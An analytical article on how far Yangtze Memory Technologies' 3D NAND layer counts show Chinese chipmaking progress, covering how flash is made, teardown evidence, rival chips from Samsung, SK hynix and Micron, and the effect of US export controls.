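# YMTC's 3D NAND layer counts as a measure of China's progress in chipmaking

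## What a layer count measures in flash memory

Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC) is China's largest maker of flash memory, which stores data in phones, laptops and servers even when the power is off. According to James and Choe of the teardown firm TechInsights, the state-owned group Tsinghua Unigroup founded the company in 2016, with China's national chip fund among the other shareholders, and its factory is in Wuhan. Modern flash chips stack their memory cells in layers, a design known as 3D NAND. YMTC's first such chip, in 2017, had 32 layers. Five years later it was selling one with 232, which Choe (2023), in *YMTC 232L Xtacking3.0*, described as the first chip above 200 layers that TechInsights had found on the market. Commentators have since used such numbers to gauge Chinese chipmaking. TechInsights' *China Does It Again* cited a later 232-layer chip, along with Huawei's 7-nanometre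 phone processor, as evidence that China was overcoming trade restrictions better than expected, and Li (2026), in *China memory catch-up broadens*, credits YMTC with "a more advanced layer mix" than its Korean rival SK hynix. How well a layer count measures progress depends on what it counts and how a maker raises it.

### How a 3D NAND chip is made

A flash cell is a transistor with a film inside it that traps electrons. Trapped electrons raise the voltage at which the transistor conducts, so the chip can read the cell by applying a voltage and checking for current. Eight distinguishable voltage levels give three bits per cell (TLC), and sixteen give four (QLC). Makers used to lay cells side by side and shrink them. Further shrinking stopped being worthwhile at around 15 nanometres, because each cell held only a few electrons and interfered with its neighbours. Starting in 2013, makers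 stood the rows of cells on end instead.

To make 3D NAND, machines first coat a silicon wafer with alternating films of silicon oxide and silicon nitride, each 20 to 30 nanometres thick, according to Patel, Xie and Wong (2023), in *NAND Flash Monopoly Broken?*. A plasma etcher then cuts billions of narrow holes through the whole stack. Further coatings line the wall of each hole with an insulator, the charge-trapping film, a second insulator and a thin tube of silicon to carry current. Next the etcher opens long slits, through which chemicals remove the nitride films and tungsten flows in to replace them. Each tungsten sheet, called a word line, acts as a gate (the control terminal of a transistor) for every hole that passes through it. A cell forms wherever a sheet surrounds a hole, so each hole contains a vertical string of cells.

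To wire the sheets, the maker cuts the stack into a staircase at the edge of the array, giving each sheet an exposed step where a vertical contact can land. Metal bit lines run across the ends of the strings, and the array connects to the control circuits, which select cells, supply voltages and pass data in and out.

A single lithography step prints the hole pattern on top of the stack and serves all the layers beneath it, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *NAND Flash Targets 1,000 Layers*. A logic chip, by contrast, gets denser largely because its maker prints finer features. Choe's measurements show that finer printing had little to do with the progress of YMTC's first four generations. The spacing of the bit lines stayed at 39 nanometres from the 32-layer chip to the 232-layer one, while storage per square millimetre rose about eighteenfold. Choe adds that 3D NAND does without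 extreme-ultraviolet lithography, the most advanced kind, which future generations of logic chips and of DRAM (a computer's working memory) require.

The hard steps are deposition and etching. Semiconductor Engineering's *Cryogenic Etch* describes holes 100 nanometres wide and up to 10 micrometres deep whose profile may vary by only 10 nanometres from top to bottom. Deposition takes 26% of capital spending on a 3D NAND line, against 18% for older flat NAND, according to TMTPost's *3D NAND闪存，藏了三张底牌*. A high layer count is therefore good evidence of skill in these two processes, for which YMTC has relied heavily on foreign tools, but weak evidence about lithography.

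A layer count needs careful interpretation even as evidence of etching ability, because makers do not have to etch the whole stack at once. Etching slows as a hole deepens, and Patel and colleagues put the practical limit in 2023 at 6 to 7 micrometres, or about 128 word lines. To go higher, a maker builds and etches one block of layers, called a deck, and then builds another on top. YMTC's 232-layer chip has two decks. If it had only one, its holes would have been 109 times as deep as they were wide, according to Yole Group's teardown study, *YMTC 232-layer 3D NAND memory*, whereas the industry's etchers are only now approaching a ratio of 70 to 1.

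Each extra deck repeats the expensive steps, and its holes have to line up with those in the deck below. The cost-modelling firm IC Knowledge, writing on SemiWiki around 2017, estimated that splitting a 96-layer stack in two would add about 14% to the cost. But a maker with weaker etching can reach a given layer count by using more decks. Solidigm, a subsidiary of SK hynix, assembled 192 layers from four decks of 48.

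### Gates, layers and density

Some of the gates along a string store no data. Selector gates near its ends switch the string on and off, and makers leave others as dummies to ease problems that come with tall stacks. James and Choe counted 73 gates in YMTC's 64-layer chip and thought the extra nine were probably five dummies and four selectors. The 232-layer chip has 253 gates, 128 in one deck and 125 in the other. Its layer count of 232 includes only the active layers, which hold data.

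Counting all gates rather than only active layers changes the headline figure by 9%. The gap also shifts over time, since active layers made up 82% of the gates in YMTC's 32-layer chip and 92% in its 232-layer chip. In a 2020 talk reported by Tom's Hardware (2020), Choe warned that the public's focus on layer count can mislead for this reason. Sources often don't say which number they are using. For YMTC's newer chip, Yole Group lists 294 layers and Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaker ships record-breakers* lists 232.

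What a buyer of storage cares about is closer to bit density, the number of gigabits on each square millimetre of chip (Gb/mm²). Layers are one factor in it out of four:

bit density ≈ active layers × bits per cell × strings per mm² of cell array × share of the chip that holds cells

In Choe's data for the 232-layer TLC chip, each string occupies 0.021 square micrometres, so perfect packing would fit about 48 million strings into a square millimetre. With 232 layers and three bits per cell, that would give 33 Gb/mm². The real chip reaches 15.03 Gb/mm², less than half of that. Slits, staircases and rows of dummy holes account for much of the difference, and a maker can raise density by reducing the area any of them takes up, without adding a layer.

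YMTC also sells a QLC chip with 232 active layers. Shilov, in *China's Blacklisted YMTC Ships World-Leading 232-Layer 3D QLC NAND*, gives its density as 19.8 Gb/mm² and that of the TLC chip as 15.47, a difference of 28% at the same layer count. Storing four bits per cell instead of three would by itself add 33%, and the measurements are not exact enough to make the remaining gap worth explaining. Yole Group also gives 15.47 for the TLC chip, but TechInsights gives 15.03, which would make the QLC chip 32% denser. The two TLC figures imply chip areas of about 66 and 68 mm², so the laboratories may have drawn the chip's edge in different places.

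A cell that stores four bits (QLC) must distinguish sixteen levels, so it has fewer electrons to spare for each than a three-bit cell (TLC), and it cannot shrink as far. Patel and colleagues report that Samsung's QLC was 40% denser than its TLC in one generation but only 20% denser two generations later.

Bits per cell are not the only reason that equal counts hide unequal chips. Tan (2023), in *Latest 3D NAND Products from YMTC, Samsung, SK hynix and Micron*, compared four chips that all have 128 active layers and three bits per cell:

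| Maker | Decks | Height of the holes (µm) | Bit density (Gb/mm²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung | 1 | 6.6 | 6.96 |
| Micron | 2 | 8.6 | 7.75 |
| SK hynix | 2 | 8.1 | 8.13 |
| YMTC | 2 | 8.5 | 8.47 |

YMTC's chip is 22% denser than Samsung's. Samsung's is arguably the more impressive piece of etching, since it is the only one with a single deck, and Tan thinks it may also have had the lowest process cost. Tan prefers to compare chips by cost per bit. Outsiders can't measure this with a microscope and have to model the yields (the share of chips that work), equipment and factory time it depends on.

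Layer count and bit density are also only loosely related in newer chips. Kioxia's *Development of a 10th Generation 2Tb 4b/cell BiCS FLASH™ product* (2026) reports 37.6 Gb/mm² for the Japanese company's 332-layer QLC design, which stores four bits per cell. Tom's Hardware's *Samsung unveils 10th Gen V-NAND* lists 28 Gb/mm² for a Samsung TLC chip, which stores three bits per cell and has more than 400 layers. At three bits per cell, Kioxia's figure would fall by a quarter to about 28 Gb/mm², matching Samsung's, although Samsung's chip has at least about 70 more layers.

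### Bonding two wafers

In early 3D NAND, the control circuits sat beside the memory cells and took up chip area that stored no data. YMTC's *About Xtacking®* puts this area at 20 to 30% of the chip. *Flexible In-NAND Cryptographic Processing for Secure Flash Storage*, a 2025 paper on data security, gives 20 to 24% for chips from three large manufacturers.

One solution is to build the circuits underneath the cells on the same wafer, as Micron did from its first generation. The circuits must then withstand all the processing of the memory above them, which limits how advanced they can be. With its 64-layer chip, YMTC instead began making the cells on one wafer and the circuits on another, then joining the two face to face through their copper contacts. This is called hybrid bonding, and YMTC calls its version Xtacking. Plasma treatment prepares the surfaces and heat strengthens the bond.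 In the 232-layer chip, Yole Group found contacts only 0.8 micrometres apart and the two wafers misaligned by 22 nanometres.

The density gain from bonding depends on which chip is used for comparison. James and Choe put YMTC's 64-layer chip at 4.41 Gb/mm², almost 30% above a 64-layer Samsung chip with its circuits beside the memory cells. A 64-layer chip from Micron and Intel, with circuits underneath the cells and no bonding, reached 4.40 Gb/mm². At 64 layers, then, the gain came from moving the circuits from beside the cells, and bonding was one way to do that.

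Bonding also lets the circuit wafer use whatever logic process suits it, which helps speed, and lets the factory process both wafers at the same time. By YMTC's own figures, this cuts at least three months from development and 20% from the manufacturing cycle. Patel and colleagues agree that shorter cycles and simpler processing can offset the added cost.

Wafer bonding is expensive. Each finished wafer of memory uses two silicon wafers, and the maker usually grinds or etches away the one that carried the cells. Bonding can also ruin a nearly complete product, and in 2020 Choe thought that YMTC's technique had potential but suffered from poor yields. Competitors have since decided that the benefits justify these drawbacks. Kioxia has bonded its wafers since its 218-layer generation, and TMTPost reports that Samsung and SK hynix are adopting the method for their next designs.

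### Why taller stacks pay less

Beyond about 300 layers, each further layer is harder to make and adds proportionally less capacity. The most obvious obstacle is the depth of the holes. *NAND flash, industry's primary storage technology*, from the Belgian research institute imec, projects about 1,000 layers by 2030, in a stack some 30 micrometres thick. Researchers at the toolmaker Tokyo Electron estimate that chips with more than 400 layers will need holes at least 8 micrometres deep in each deck if makers keep to two decks. Longer strings also have more electrical resistance, so less current reaches the contact when the chip reads a cell.

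Thinner layers let a chipmaker add gates without deepening the holes in proportion. YMTC's 232-layer chip has 79% more gates than its 128-layer chip, but its holes are only 41% deeper, partly because the company cut the minimum spacing between word lines from 58 to 48 nanometres. The industry's spacing is now about 40 nanometres. Imec warns that below that, neighbouring cells interfere with one another and trapped charge drifts along the string, so the chip retains data less well. The thinner insulation between word lines is also more likely to break down under the high voltages used for writing, according to *Vertical NAND in a Ferroelectric-driven Paradigm Shift* (2025).

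Stress in the films is another problem. Oxide films push outward and nitride films pull inward, and over hundreds of layers these forces can bend the wafer, distort the pattern or crack the structure. Small errors in flatness also add up, and a second or third deck has to be built on any unevenness left by the one below.

Taller stacks also take more time and money to make. IC Knowledge put some of the deep etches at 30 to 60 minutes per wafer when 64 layers was the state of the art. A simple model shows why adding layers brings smaller and smaller savings. If a wafer costs a fixed amount F plus an amount c for each of its L layers, the cost per layer is F/L + c. Going from 100 layers to 200 saves F/200 per layer, while going from 300 to 400 saves F/1200, a sixth as much. These savings are partly offset by a rise in c, because deeper holes take longer to etch and extra decks repeat sequences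 of steps. TMTPost's account of the industry in September 2026 is consistent with this. It says that past 300 layers, cost per bit falls more slowly because production cycles are longer, equipment is more expensive and yields improve more slowly.

None of this prevents manufacturers from adding layers, and Samsung and Kioxia still aim for 1,000 around 2030. But much of the competition has moved to improvements that don't change the layer count: bonding wafers, storing a fourth bit in each cell, and making word lines from molybdenum, which conducts better than tungsten at these dimensions.

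## YMTC's layer counts against Samsung, SK hynix and Micron

YMTC has become secretive about its chips. It left the layer count out of the specifications of a design that went on sale in 2024, and it never formally announced the next one. Outsiders know about both mainly through teardowns, especially those by TechInsights. Samsung, SK hynix and Micron, by contrast, often announce a chip long before a laboratory can buy one. Whether YMTC leads or trails them therefore depends partly on whether one dates a chip by the maker's announcement, the start of volume production or the first teardown.

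### How a teardown establishes a count

TechInsights analysts buy a drive, read the date code on its memory packages, then open the packages and photograph the dies, the pieces of silicon inside. A marking on each die identifies the design, and the photograph shows how many planes, or sections that can work independently, the memory array has. The analysts then cut through the array and count the gates in an electron-microscope image.

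YMTC presented its 232-layer chip in August 2022 as part of a design generation called Xtacking 3.0, and said in a press release that every version of its ZhiTai TiPlus7100 drive used Xtacking 3.0. In early November, TechInsights bought the 512-gigabyte and 1-terabyte versions to look for the chip. Tan reported in *YMTC’s Xtacking 3.0* that the packages carried a date code from September 2022, which was consistent with a new product. But the dies had four planes, while YMTC had described a chip with six, and the cross-section contained 141 gates, the same number as YMTC's existing 128-layer chip.

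Later that month TechInsights found the new chip in another company's drive, the 2-terabyte HikSemi CC700, and announced the discovery in *YMTC's Xtacking 3.0, first to 200+ layers* (2022). These dies carried a different marking and had six planes and 253 gates.

The false start may have come from treating the name of a design generation as a layer count. Tom's Hardware lists a 128-layer chip with 141 gates among YMTC's Xtacking 3.0 products, so the press release may have been accurate. However, Tan found neither of the wiring changes YMTC had advertised for Xtacking 3.0. A drive's name doesn't reliably indicate its layer count either. Two years later, TechInsights opened a special edition of the same TiPlus7100 and found a chip with 160 layers.

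A successful teardown proves that some drives on sale contain the chip, but it does not show how many chips the factory makes or what share of them work. A cross-section also does not directly reveal which gates store data, so analysts have to infer the number of active layers from other evidence if the maker does not disclose it.

### From 32 layers to 294 gates

YMTC followed its 32-layer chip of October 2017 with a 64-layer one, which entered mass production in September 2019, according to KrASIA's *YMTC moves toward A-share listing amid memory chip supercycle*. When TechInsights saw the 64-layer chip in full production in 2020, the market leaders had already passed 90 layers, and TechInsights judged YMTC to be about one generation behind.

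YMTC then caught up by skipping steps, going from 64 layers to 128 without a 96-layer product, and from 128 to 232 without a 176-layer one (Choe, *Now, YMTC is a Leading Pioneer in 3D NAND*, 2023). These jumps made its progress look more sudden than it was. While its rivals were selling 176-layer chips with densities of 10.3 to 11.0 Gb/mm², YMTC's best chip reached only 8.5 Gb/mm².

The 232-layer chip reached a density of 15.0. Tan's *Comparison* (2023) put the rivals' upcoming chips of the same class at roughly 14.5 to 14.8, so YMTC's advantage was only about 2 to 4%. The chip was remarkable for how early it reached the market. A four-bit (QLC) version followed in July 2023, in the ZhiTai Ti600 drive, and was the first QLC chip with more than 200 active layers that TechInsights had seen.

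YMTC's layer count fell in August 2024 with the first chip from its next design generation, Xtacking 4.0. The chip appeared in a special edition of the TiPlus7100 drive named after the video game *Black Myth: Wukong*. TechInsights' *YMTC's New Xtacking4.0* reports that the chip has 160 active layers and 180 gates. TechInsights' *YMTC's Memory Developments Highlight China's Strong Position* links the lower count to a move to Chinese manufacturing equipment.

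The chip had 31% fewer active layers than the 232-layer chip but stored only 16% less data per square millimetre, at 12.66 Gb/mm², so each layer contributed about 22% more. Density per layer had hardly changed from the 64-layer chip to the 232-layer one, so YMTC's earlier gains had come almost entirely from adding layers. The gain per layer in this chip came from its layout, and TechInsights attributes most of it to a new arrangement of the channel holes.

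In early 2025 TechInsights found a taller Xtacking 4.0 chip in the ZhiTai TiPro9000. It had 294 gates, 150 in the lower deck and 144 in the upper, the most that TechInsights had seen in a commercial product.

### How many of the 294 gates store data

Sources disagree about the number of active layers in this chip. Yole Group's *YMTC 294L 3D NAND* gives 232, based on Yole's own teardown. heise online's *YMTC* reports that TechInsights assumes around 270. Huxiu's *长江存储IPO，会是“王者归来”序章吗* (2026), an article on YMTC's planned share listing, gives 267 layers for the company's most advanced product in mass production but doesn't name the chip.

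One way to test these figures is to compare them with YMTC's earlier designs. In each of the five that TechInsights measured, 82% to 92% of the gates store data and 7 to 21 do not. If the new chip had only 232 active layers, 79% of its gates would store data and 62 would not, about three times as many as in any of those five designs.

The 160-layer chip is the closest comparison for the 294-gate chip because both belong to the same generation. At its ratio of 160 active layers to 180 gates, the 294-gate chip would have 261 active layers. The 232-layer chip's ratio gives 270, which matches TechInsights' estimate, and the 128-layer chip's ratio gives 267.

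Density is a second test. It rose by about 33%, from 15.47 Gb/mm² in the previous 232-layer chip, according to Shilov, to about 20.5 Gb/mm² in the new one, according to heise online. Both chips store three bits per cell, so the increase is the gain from added layers multiplied by the gain from layout.

| Active layers assumed | Gates storing no data | Gain from added layers | Gain left to layout |
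|---|---|---|---|
| 232 | 62 | 0% | 33% |
| 261 | 33 | 13% | 18% |
| 267 | 27 | 15% | 15% |
| 270 | 24 | 16% | 14% |

If one starts instead from TechInsights' lower density for the older chip, 15.03 Gb/mm², each layout figure rises by three or four percentage points.

Layout did improve. Yole Group found that YMTC had replaced the staircase with connectors between the layers, and says that the design cut the area of the die by more than 25%. Because the two chips have the same capacity, a 25% cut in area is the same as a 33% rise in density. The figure therefore cannot show whether layout produced the whole rise, as a count of 232 would imply, or only part of it.

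The 160-layer chip is a more informative comparison. It stores 0.079 Gb/mm² per active layer. With 261 to 270 active layers, the 294-gate chip would store almost the same amount per layer, between 0.076 and 0.079 Gb/mm². With 232, it would store 0.088 Gb/mm², and the layout would have to improve by a further 12% within one design generation.

Neither test is conclusive. YMTC may have added spare gates to improve its yield, a possibility Tom's Hardware raised when it reported an expected 232 active layers. The taller chip may also have a better layout. Still, both tests favour a number in the 260s. Huxiu's 267 most plausibly refers to this chip and is the figure used below.

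The choice between active layers and gates also affects comparisons with other companies. SK hynix's "321-layer" chip has 321 active layers and 346 gates, according to TechInsights' *SK hynix H25GTD0 321-Layer (V9) 1 Tb TLC 3D NAND Process Flow*. YMTC's chip has 54 fewer active layers and 52 fewer gates. Comparing YMTC's 294 gates with SK hynix's 321 active layers understates the gap as 27.

### The rivals' newest chips

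Micron was the first of the three rivals to ship a chip in the class YMTC reached in early 2025. Micron (2024) announced on 30 July 2024 that its ninth-generation flash was in volume production and shipping in its 2650 drive. The company did not give a layer count, but Tom's Hardware lists 276 layers and 21.0 Gb/mm², both slightly higher than the figures for YMTC's chip. In March 2026, Micron said in its *Fiscal Q2 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2026) that it was still expanding production of this generation and expected it to make up most of its flash output, measured in bits, by the middle of the year.

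Samsung was mass-producing a 286-layer chip by late 2024, according to KED Global's *Samsung to unveil 400-layer bonding vertical NAND for AI servers by 2026*. Tom's Hardware lists this ninth-generation chip at 17 Gb/mm². If that figure is right, YMTC's chip is about 20% denser with roughly 19 fewer layers.

Samsung's tenth generation is a much larger step. *V10 BV-NAND* describes more than 400 word lines in three decks, wafer bonding, and a density more than 58% above the previous generation's. A 58% increase on 17 Gb/mm² would give about 27 Gb/mm², close to the 28 that Samsung reported when it presented the design at a chip conference.

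It is less clear whether customers are receiving the chip in quantity. TrendForce reported that Samsung planned mass production for the second half of 2026 but had placed few equipment orders by May. TrendForce's *Samsung Unveils Industry-First 400+ Layer V10 BV-NAND* (2026) cites a Korean newspaper's July report that production was under way and that Nvidia was receiving the chips. When Samsung showed the chip in August, its engineers spoke only of "mass-production readiness". Shaik's *Samsung unveils groundbreaking storage chip with over 400 layers* (2026) noted that the company had not announced when it would be available.

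SK hynix has the clearest lead in chips that outsiders have examined. The Taiwanese news site cnyes reported in early 2025 that SK hynix was already mass-producing 321-layer flash. That August, the company said in a press release carried by Vietnam Investment Review (*SK hynix stacks 321 layers, storage leaps*, 2025) that it had begun mass-producing a four-bit version (QLC). TechInsights first found the three-bit version (TLC) in early 2026 and measured its bit density at 23.52 Gb/mm², about 15% higher than that of YMTC's chip.

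SK hynix reached its higher count by using three decks instead of two. Its 346 gates average about 115 per deck, whereas YMTC's two decks hold 150 and 144. The 54-layer gap is therefore not evidence that SK hynix can etch through more layers at once.

SK hynix showed its next chip, with 375 layers, in August 2026. According to StorageReview's *SK hynix at FMS 2026*, it is the company's first flash product to use wafer bonding, and SK hynix plans to mass-produce data-centre drives based on it in the first half of 2027. Mujtaba, in *SK Hynix Races Samsung to 400+ Layer NAND*, expected production of the chip itself to start by the end of 2026. TrendForce reported that the company had aimed for around 400 layers but lowered the target because taller stacks were too complex to manufacture.

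| Chip | Announced | Volume production | First teardown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung, 236 layers | samples in mid-2021 | still in preparation in November 2022 | none by December 2022 |
| Micron, 232 layers | July 2022 | July 2022 | drive obtained by March 2023 |
| YMTC, 232 layers | August 2022 | by November 2022 | November 2022 |
| SK hynix, 238 layers | August 2022 | planned for first half of 2023 | used a drive shown in August 2023 |
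| Micron, 276 layers | July 2024 | July 2024 | none by early 2025 |
| Samsung, 286 layers | by late 2024 | by late 2024 | none by early 2025 |
| YMTC, about 267 layers | no formal announcement | by early 2025 | early 2025 |
| SK hynix, 321 layers | by early 2025 | by early 2025 (TLC); August 2025 (QLC) | early 2026 |
| SK hynix, 375 layers | August 2026 | expected by end of 2026 | none known |
| Samsung, over 400 layers | August 2026 | reported in July 2026, unconfirmed | none known |

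*Note: Kioxia sells a 218-layer chip and has a 332-layer one on the way. The blog post *Kioxia ramps 332-layer NAND as Samsung and SK Hynix pull back*, from Borecraft, puts volume output of the newer chip between April 2026 and March 2027, but this is weak evidence.*

The dates in the table are not equally reliable. Micron's date for its 276-layer chip and SK hynix's date for its QLC chip come from company press releases. YMTC's production dates are based on when its chips turned up in drives, so production must have started earlier.

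### Lead or lag in months

Three comparisons show how much YMTC's lag depends on the dating rule. Each measures YMTC against the first rival to have a comparable chip in volume production. YMTC has no chip with more than 300 layers, so its lag in that category is counted to December 2026.

| Class of chip | By announcement | By volume production | By first teardown |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 230 layers, against Micron | 1 month behind | up to 4 months behind | about 3 months ahead |
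| About 270 layers, against Micron | YMTC made no announcement | up to 6–8 months behind | ahead, margin unknown |
| Over 300 layers, against SK hynix | at least 20 months behind | at least 20 months behind | at least 8 months behind |

How YMTC compares also depends on the rival chosen. In 2022 YMTC presented its 232-layer chip in the same month as SK hynix presented its 238-layer one, and had it in production two to seven months before SK hynix planned to start. But Clarke noted in *China's YMTC confirms lead in 3D NAND flash memory* that Samsung had sampled a chip with more than 200 layers about a year before YMTC presented its own.

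Teardown dates favour YMTC because many of its chips end up in retail drives in China, which a laboratory can buy as soon as they go on sale. Its rivals often sell new chips first to customers whose products reach shops later or not at all. Micron first shipped its 276-layer chip in a drive for PC makers, while customers were still testing a consumer version. SK hynix held back its 321-layer QLC chip until customers had finished validating it.

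In early 2025, heise online mistakenly reported that China again had the most advanced flash memory. Micron had already been shipping a chip with slightly more layers than YMTC's, and about the same density, for roughly six months.

Comparing companies by their announcements has the opposite bias. It favors companies that seek publicity and counts plans that may change, as SK hynix's 400-layer plan did. It also leaves out a chip that YMTC chose not to announce.

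Volume production is the fairest basis for comparison, although YMTC's dates for it are the least certain. Micron set a useful standard in its own comparisons by counting a competing chip as on the market only if the maker was producing more than 10,000 units a month for a drive on public sale. A teardown cannot show whether YMTC had reached that level when its chips first appeared.

On this basis, YMTC was a few months behind the leader in 2022, at most about eight months behind in early 2025, and at least 20 months behind in chips with more than 300 layers. The lag looks smaller in density. By the figures above, YMTC's best known chip is about 2% less dense than Micron's and 13% less dense than SK hynix's 321-layer TLC chip. Samsung's tenth generation would widen the gap to about 27% once it ships in volume.

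YMTC's sixth generation is still in development. In early 2025, cnyes reported that the company had largely finished a design called Xtacking 5.0, which might match SK hynix's 321 layers. But according to Huxiu, YMTC disclosed nothing about it in the prospectus for its share listing. The company's production had reached only 267 layers by August 2026.

TechInsights had foreseen a slowdown. It considered it "almost impossible" for YMTC to keep up its pace of innovation, because development costs multiply with each generation and sanctions on manufacturing equipment would hold the company back. In 2022 Clarke quoted its view that YMTC would be the uncontested leader in flash technology before 2030 if it did keep up that pace.

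## What US export controls did to YMTC and how it responded

The US Commerce Department imposed the sanctions that TechInsights expected to slow YMTC mainly through two rules, which took effect ten weeks apart in late 2022. One applies to any factory in China that makes advanced chips, whoever owns it, and the other applies to YMTC by name.

### The 128-layer rule and the Entity List

The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) introduced the first rule on 7 October 2022. The rule requires exporters to get a licence for any item under US export jurisdiction that they know will help develop or produce chips at a Chinese factory that makes flash memory with 128 layers or more. It sets separate thresholds for logic chips and DRAM. Exporters who do not know what the factory makes still need a licence for chipmaking equipment, materials and software.

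The export rule applies based on what a factory makes, regardless of what the exported machine can do. A factory that builds a chip from two 64-layer decks falls under the rule because the chip has 128 layers. Tom's Hardware instead describes the rule as a ban on tools that can make flash with more than 128 layers, and adds that Washington cannot prohibit the stacking of decks. YMTC can still stack decks with machines it had already installed.

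The clause does not specify whether to count active layers or all gates. This made no difference for YMTC in 2022, because its 64-layer chip had 73 gates and its 128-layer chip had 141, so each chip fell on the same side of the threshold by either count.

Another part of the rule, in force from 12 October, requires US citizens, permanent residents and companies to have a licence to supply or service equipment at such a factory, even if the equipment is outside US jurisdiction. An American engineer therefore needs a licence to repair a Japanese machine in Wuhan.

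The second rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions and Revisions to the Entity List* (2022), took effect on 16 December. It named YMTC and its Japanese subsidiary.

| | October 2022 rule | Entity List placement |
|---|---|---|
| When it applies | The factory is in China and makes flash with 128 layers or more | YMTC is a party to the transaction |
| What needs a licence | Items for developing or producing chips there | All items under US export jurisdiction |
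| How officials judge applications | Presumption of denial, but case by case if the factory's owner has its headquarters in the US or certain partner countries | Presumption of denial |
| Reason given | Military uses of advanced chips | Risk that YMTC would divert goods to Huawei and Hikvision |

The October rule contains little about flash in particular. It mentions "greater data storage capability" among the military advantages of advanced chips, but its detailed example is a type of logic transistor. The December notice cites information about a risk of diversion but contains no accusation that YMTC supplied the two companies with American goods.

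The listing stopped YMTC from getting around the October rule by building a separate factory for chips with fewer than 128 layers and equipping it with American machines. YMTC could still buy some foreign goods because it did not receive the stricter designation that the same notice gave to 21 organisations in the AI chip sector. That designation extends the licence requirement to more products made outside the US.

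YMTC's 232-layer chip cannot show that either rule failed, because YMTC had presented it before the first rule took effect and was selling it before the second. The company had therefore developed the chip and equipped a production line while it could still buy American tools. The four-bit (QLC) version of July 2023 has the same number of layers, so it is weak evidence too.

### Why the rule also binds Samsung and SK hynix

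The October rule applies to factories based on their location, so it also covers Samsung's flash plant in Xi'an and SK hynix's in Dalian. Washington reviews licence applications from these companies case by case because South Korea is a partner country, so they can obtain licences that YMTC would almost certainly be refused. They need a new US authorisation every year to import American machines, according to Jornal 24 Horas' *YMTC planeja usar até 70% de equipamentos chineses em nova fábrica* (2026), which cites a Reuters report.

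Samsung is converting Xi'an to 286-layer chips, and SK hynix is upgrading Dalian from 192 layers to 240 or more. *세계 3위 中 YMTC, 낸드 장비 국산화 최대 70% 추진…삼성·SK 추격* (임, 2026) mentions reports that Washington has put a licence to expand Dalian on hold. Equipment for the existing plant is still arriving normally, and the process for next year's licence is under way.

Comparing YMTC with its rivals' Chinese factories therefore makes YMTC look stronger against those rivals than it is. The Korean companies make their chips with the most layers elsewhere, and the licence system gives them a reason to be cautious about upgrading in China. Dalian's older output may also partly explain why SK hynix's overall mix of layers looks less advanced than YMTC's.

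### The Pentagon's list and a proposed tightening

The US Defense Department keeps a separate list of what it considers Chinese military companies. According to Caixin Global (2025), it added YMTC in January 2024 and again in January 2025, both times without warning. YMTC sued in December 2025. According to Law360's *YANGTZE MEMORY TECHNOLOGIES COMPANY, LTD. v. U.S. DEPARTMENT OF DEFENSE et al* (2026), YMTC told the court in April 2026 that it designs its products solely for civilian uses, and the department answered in May that they have military applications and that it had "substantial" evidence for the label.

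On 13 February 2026 the Department of Defense released a new list that left out YMTC and the DRAM maker ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), then withdrew it without explanation, Space War reported. The notice it published on 10 June (Department of Defense, 2026) is almost identical to the February one but includes both companies, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026).

The Pentagon's 1260H listing of YMTC has little practical effect on the company's chipmaking. Geopolitechs' *Beijing's Calibrated Response to the 1260H Designations* explains that the Pentagon has been barred since 30 June 2026 from signing or renewing contracts directly with listed companies. This hurts YMTC's reputation and loses it potential customers, but it does not limit which machines the company can buy.

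The MATCH Act, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives on 2 April 2026, would matter much more. According to Tom's Hardware's *YMTC's third Wuhan fab clears Beijing's 50% local tooling threshold*, it would impose a China-wide ban on exports of immersion lithography machines, which print through a film of water, and cryogenic etchers, which cut deep holes at very low temperatures. Allies such as the Netherlands and Japan would have 150 days to align their own controls. The bill would also place further restrictions on YMTC by name. Analysts at the brokerage Bernstein called it "far stricter" than earlier measures and thought it could hold China's advanced chipmaking capacity at its current level.

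### What YMTC lost

The October rule had effects within days. The Wall Street Journal reported that month that the American toolmakers KLA and Lam Research were pulling staff out of YMTC's factory and had suspended support for equipment there. Nikkei Asia reported that Apple had frozen a plan to use YMTC's flash in iPhones. Neither US rule prohibits buying YMTC's chips, so Apple was responding to political pressure.

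In December 2022 the US added YMTC to the Entity List, which put its remaining American supplies at risk. Alper (2022) reported in *Biden blacklists China's YMTC, crackdowns on AI chip sector* that suppliers could no longer ship US goods to YMTC without a licence that was hard to get.

These losses did not stop production. YMTC's first two factories ran at 97.9% of capacity in 2025 and 98% in the first quarter of 2026, more than three years after the listing, according to 임, even though only about 20% of their equipment is Chinese. Utilisation does not measure yield, though, so a factory can run at full capacity and still discard many of its chips.

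The controls are more likely to have hurt YMTC's growth. Its two factories together process about 200,000 wafers a month, and its third was due to start only in late 2026. It is hard to say how much sooner the third would have opened without the controls, because the 2023 memory slump also gave YMTC a reason to delay.

### Why the layer count fell to 160

The 160-layer chip of August 2024 is the most cited sign that the controls damaged YMTC's technology. TechInsights believes YMTC chose a simpler, smaller chip to cope with low yields from immature Chinese equipment. Part of its evidence is a mark on the chip shaped like two peaks. TechInsights tentatively links the mark to Wudang Shan, a mountain whose name YMTC is rumoured to use for its project to switch to domestic tools.

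This argument is partly circular, because TechInsights attributes the low layer count to Chinese tools and then treats the low count as further evidence that YMTC used them. The mark is independent evidence, but a pair of peaks could have other explanations, since microscopy cannot show which machine etched a hole.

The chip's small size is consistent with a yield problem. It measures 40 square millimetres, against about 68 for the 232-layer chip, which stores twice as much. If fatal defects fall at random, the share of working chips is e^(−AD), where A is the chip's area and D is the number of fatal defects per unit of area. With one fatal defect per square centimetre, about 67% of the smaller chips would work and 51% of the larger ones. But YMTC could have made a small chip with 232 layers by halving its capacity, so low yields explain the cut in layers only if the taller stack itself caused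 the defects.

Another plausible explanation is that YMTC planned the 160-layer chip as a cheaper product alongside a taller one, since the 294-gate chip from the same design generation followed within months. However, the 160-layer chip stores 16% less per square millimetre than the 232-layer one, so at equal yields its wafers must cost at least 16% less to match it on cost per bit. Because it has 31% fewer layers, costs that rise with the number of layers would have to make up more than half the cost of a 232-layer wafer to save that much. If the 232-layer chip had a lower yield, the required saving would be smaller, so both explanations could be true.

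The 2023 slump is a weaker explanation. The timing fits, and YMTC lost money that year, but a company short of cash would more likely have kept selling the 232-layer chip than paid for a new design with a new arrangement of holes. It probably wouldn't also have developed a taller chip at the same time. Micron and Samsung went through the same slump and raised their layer counts.

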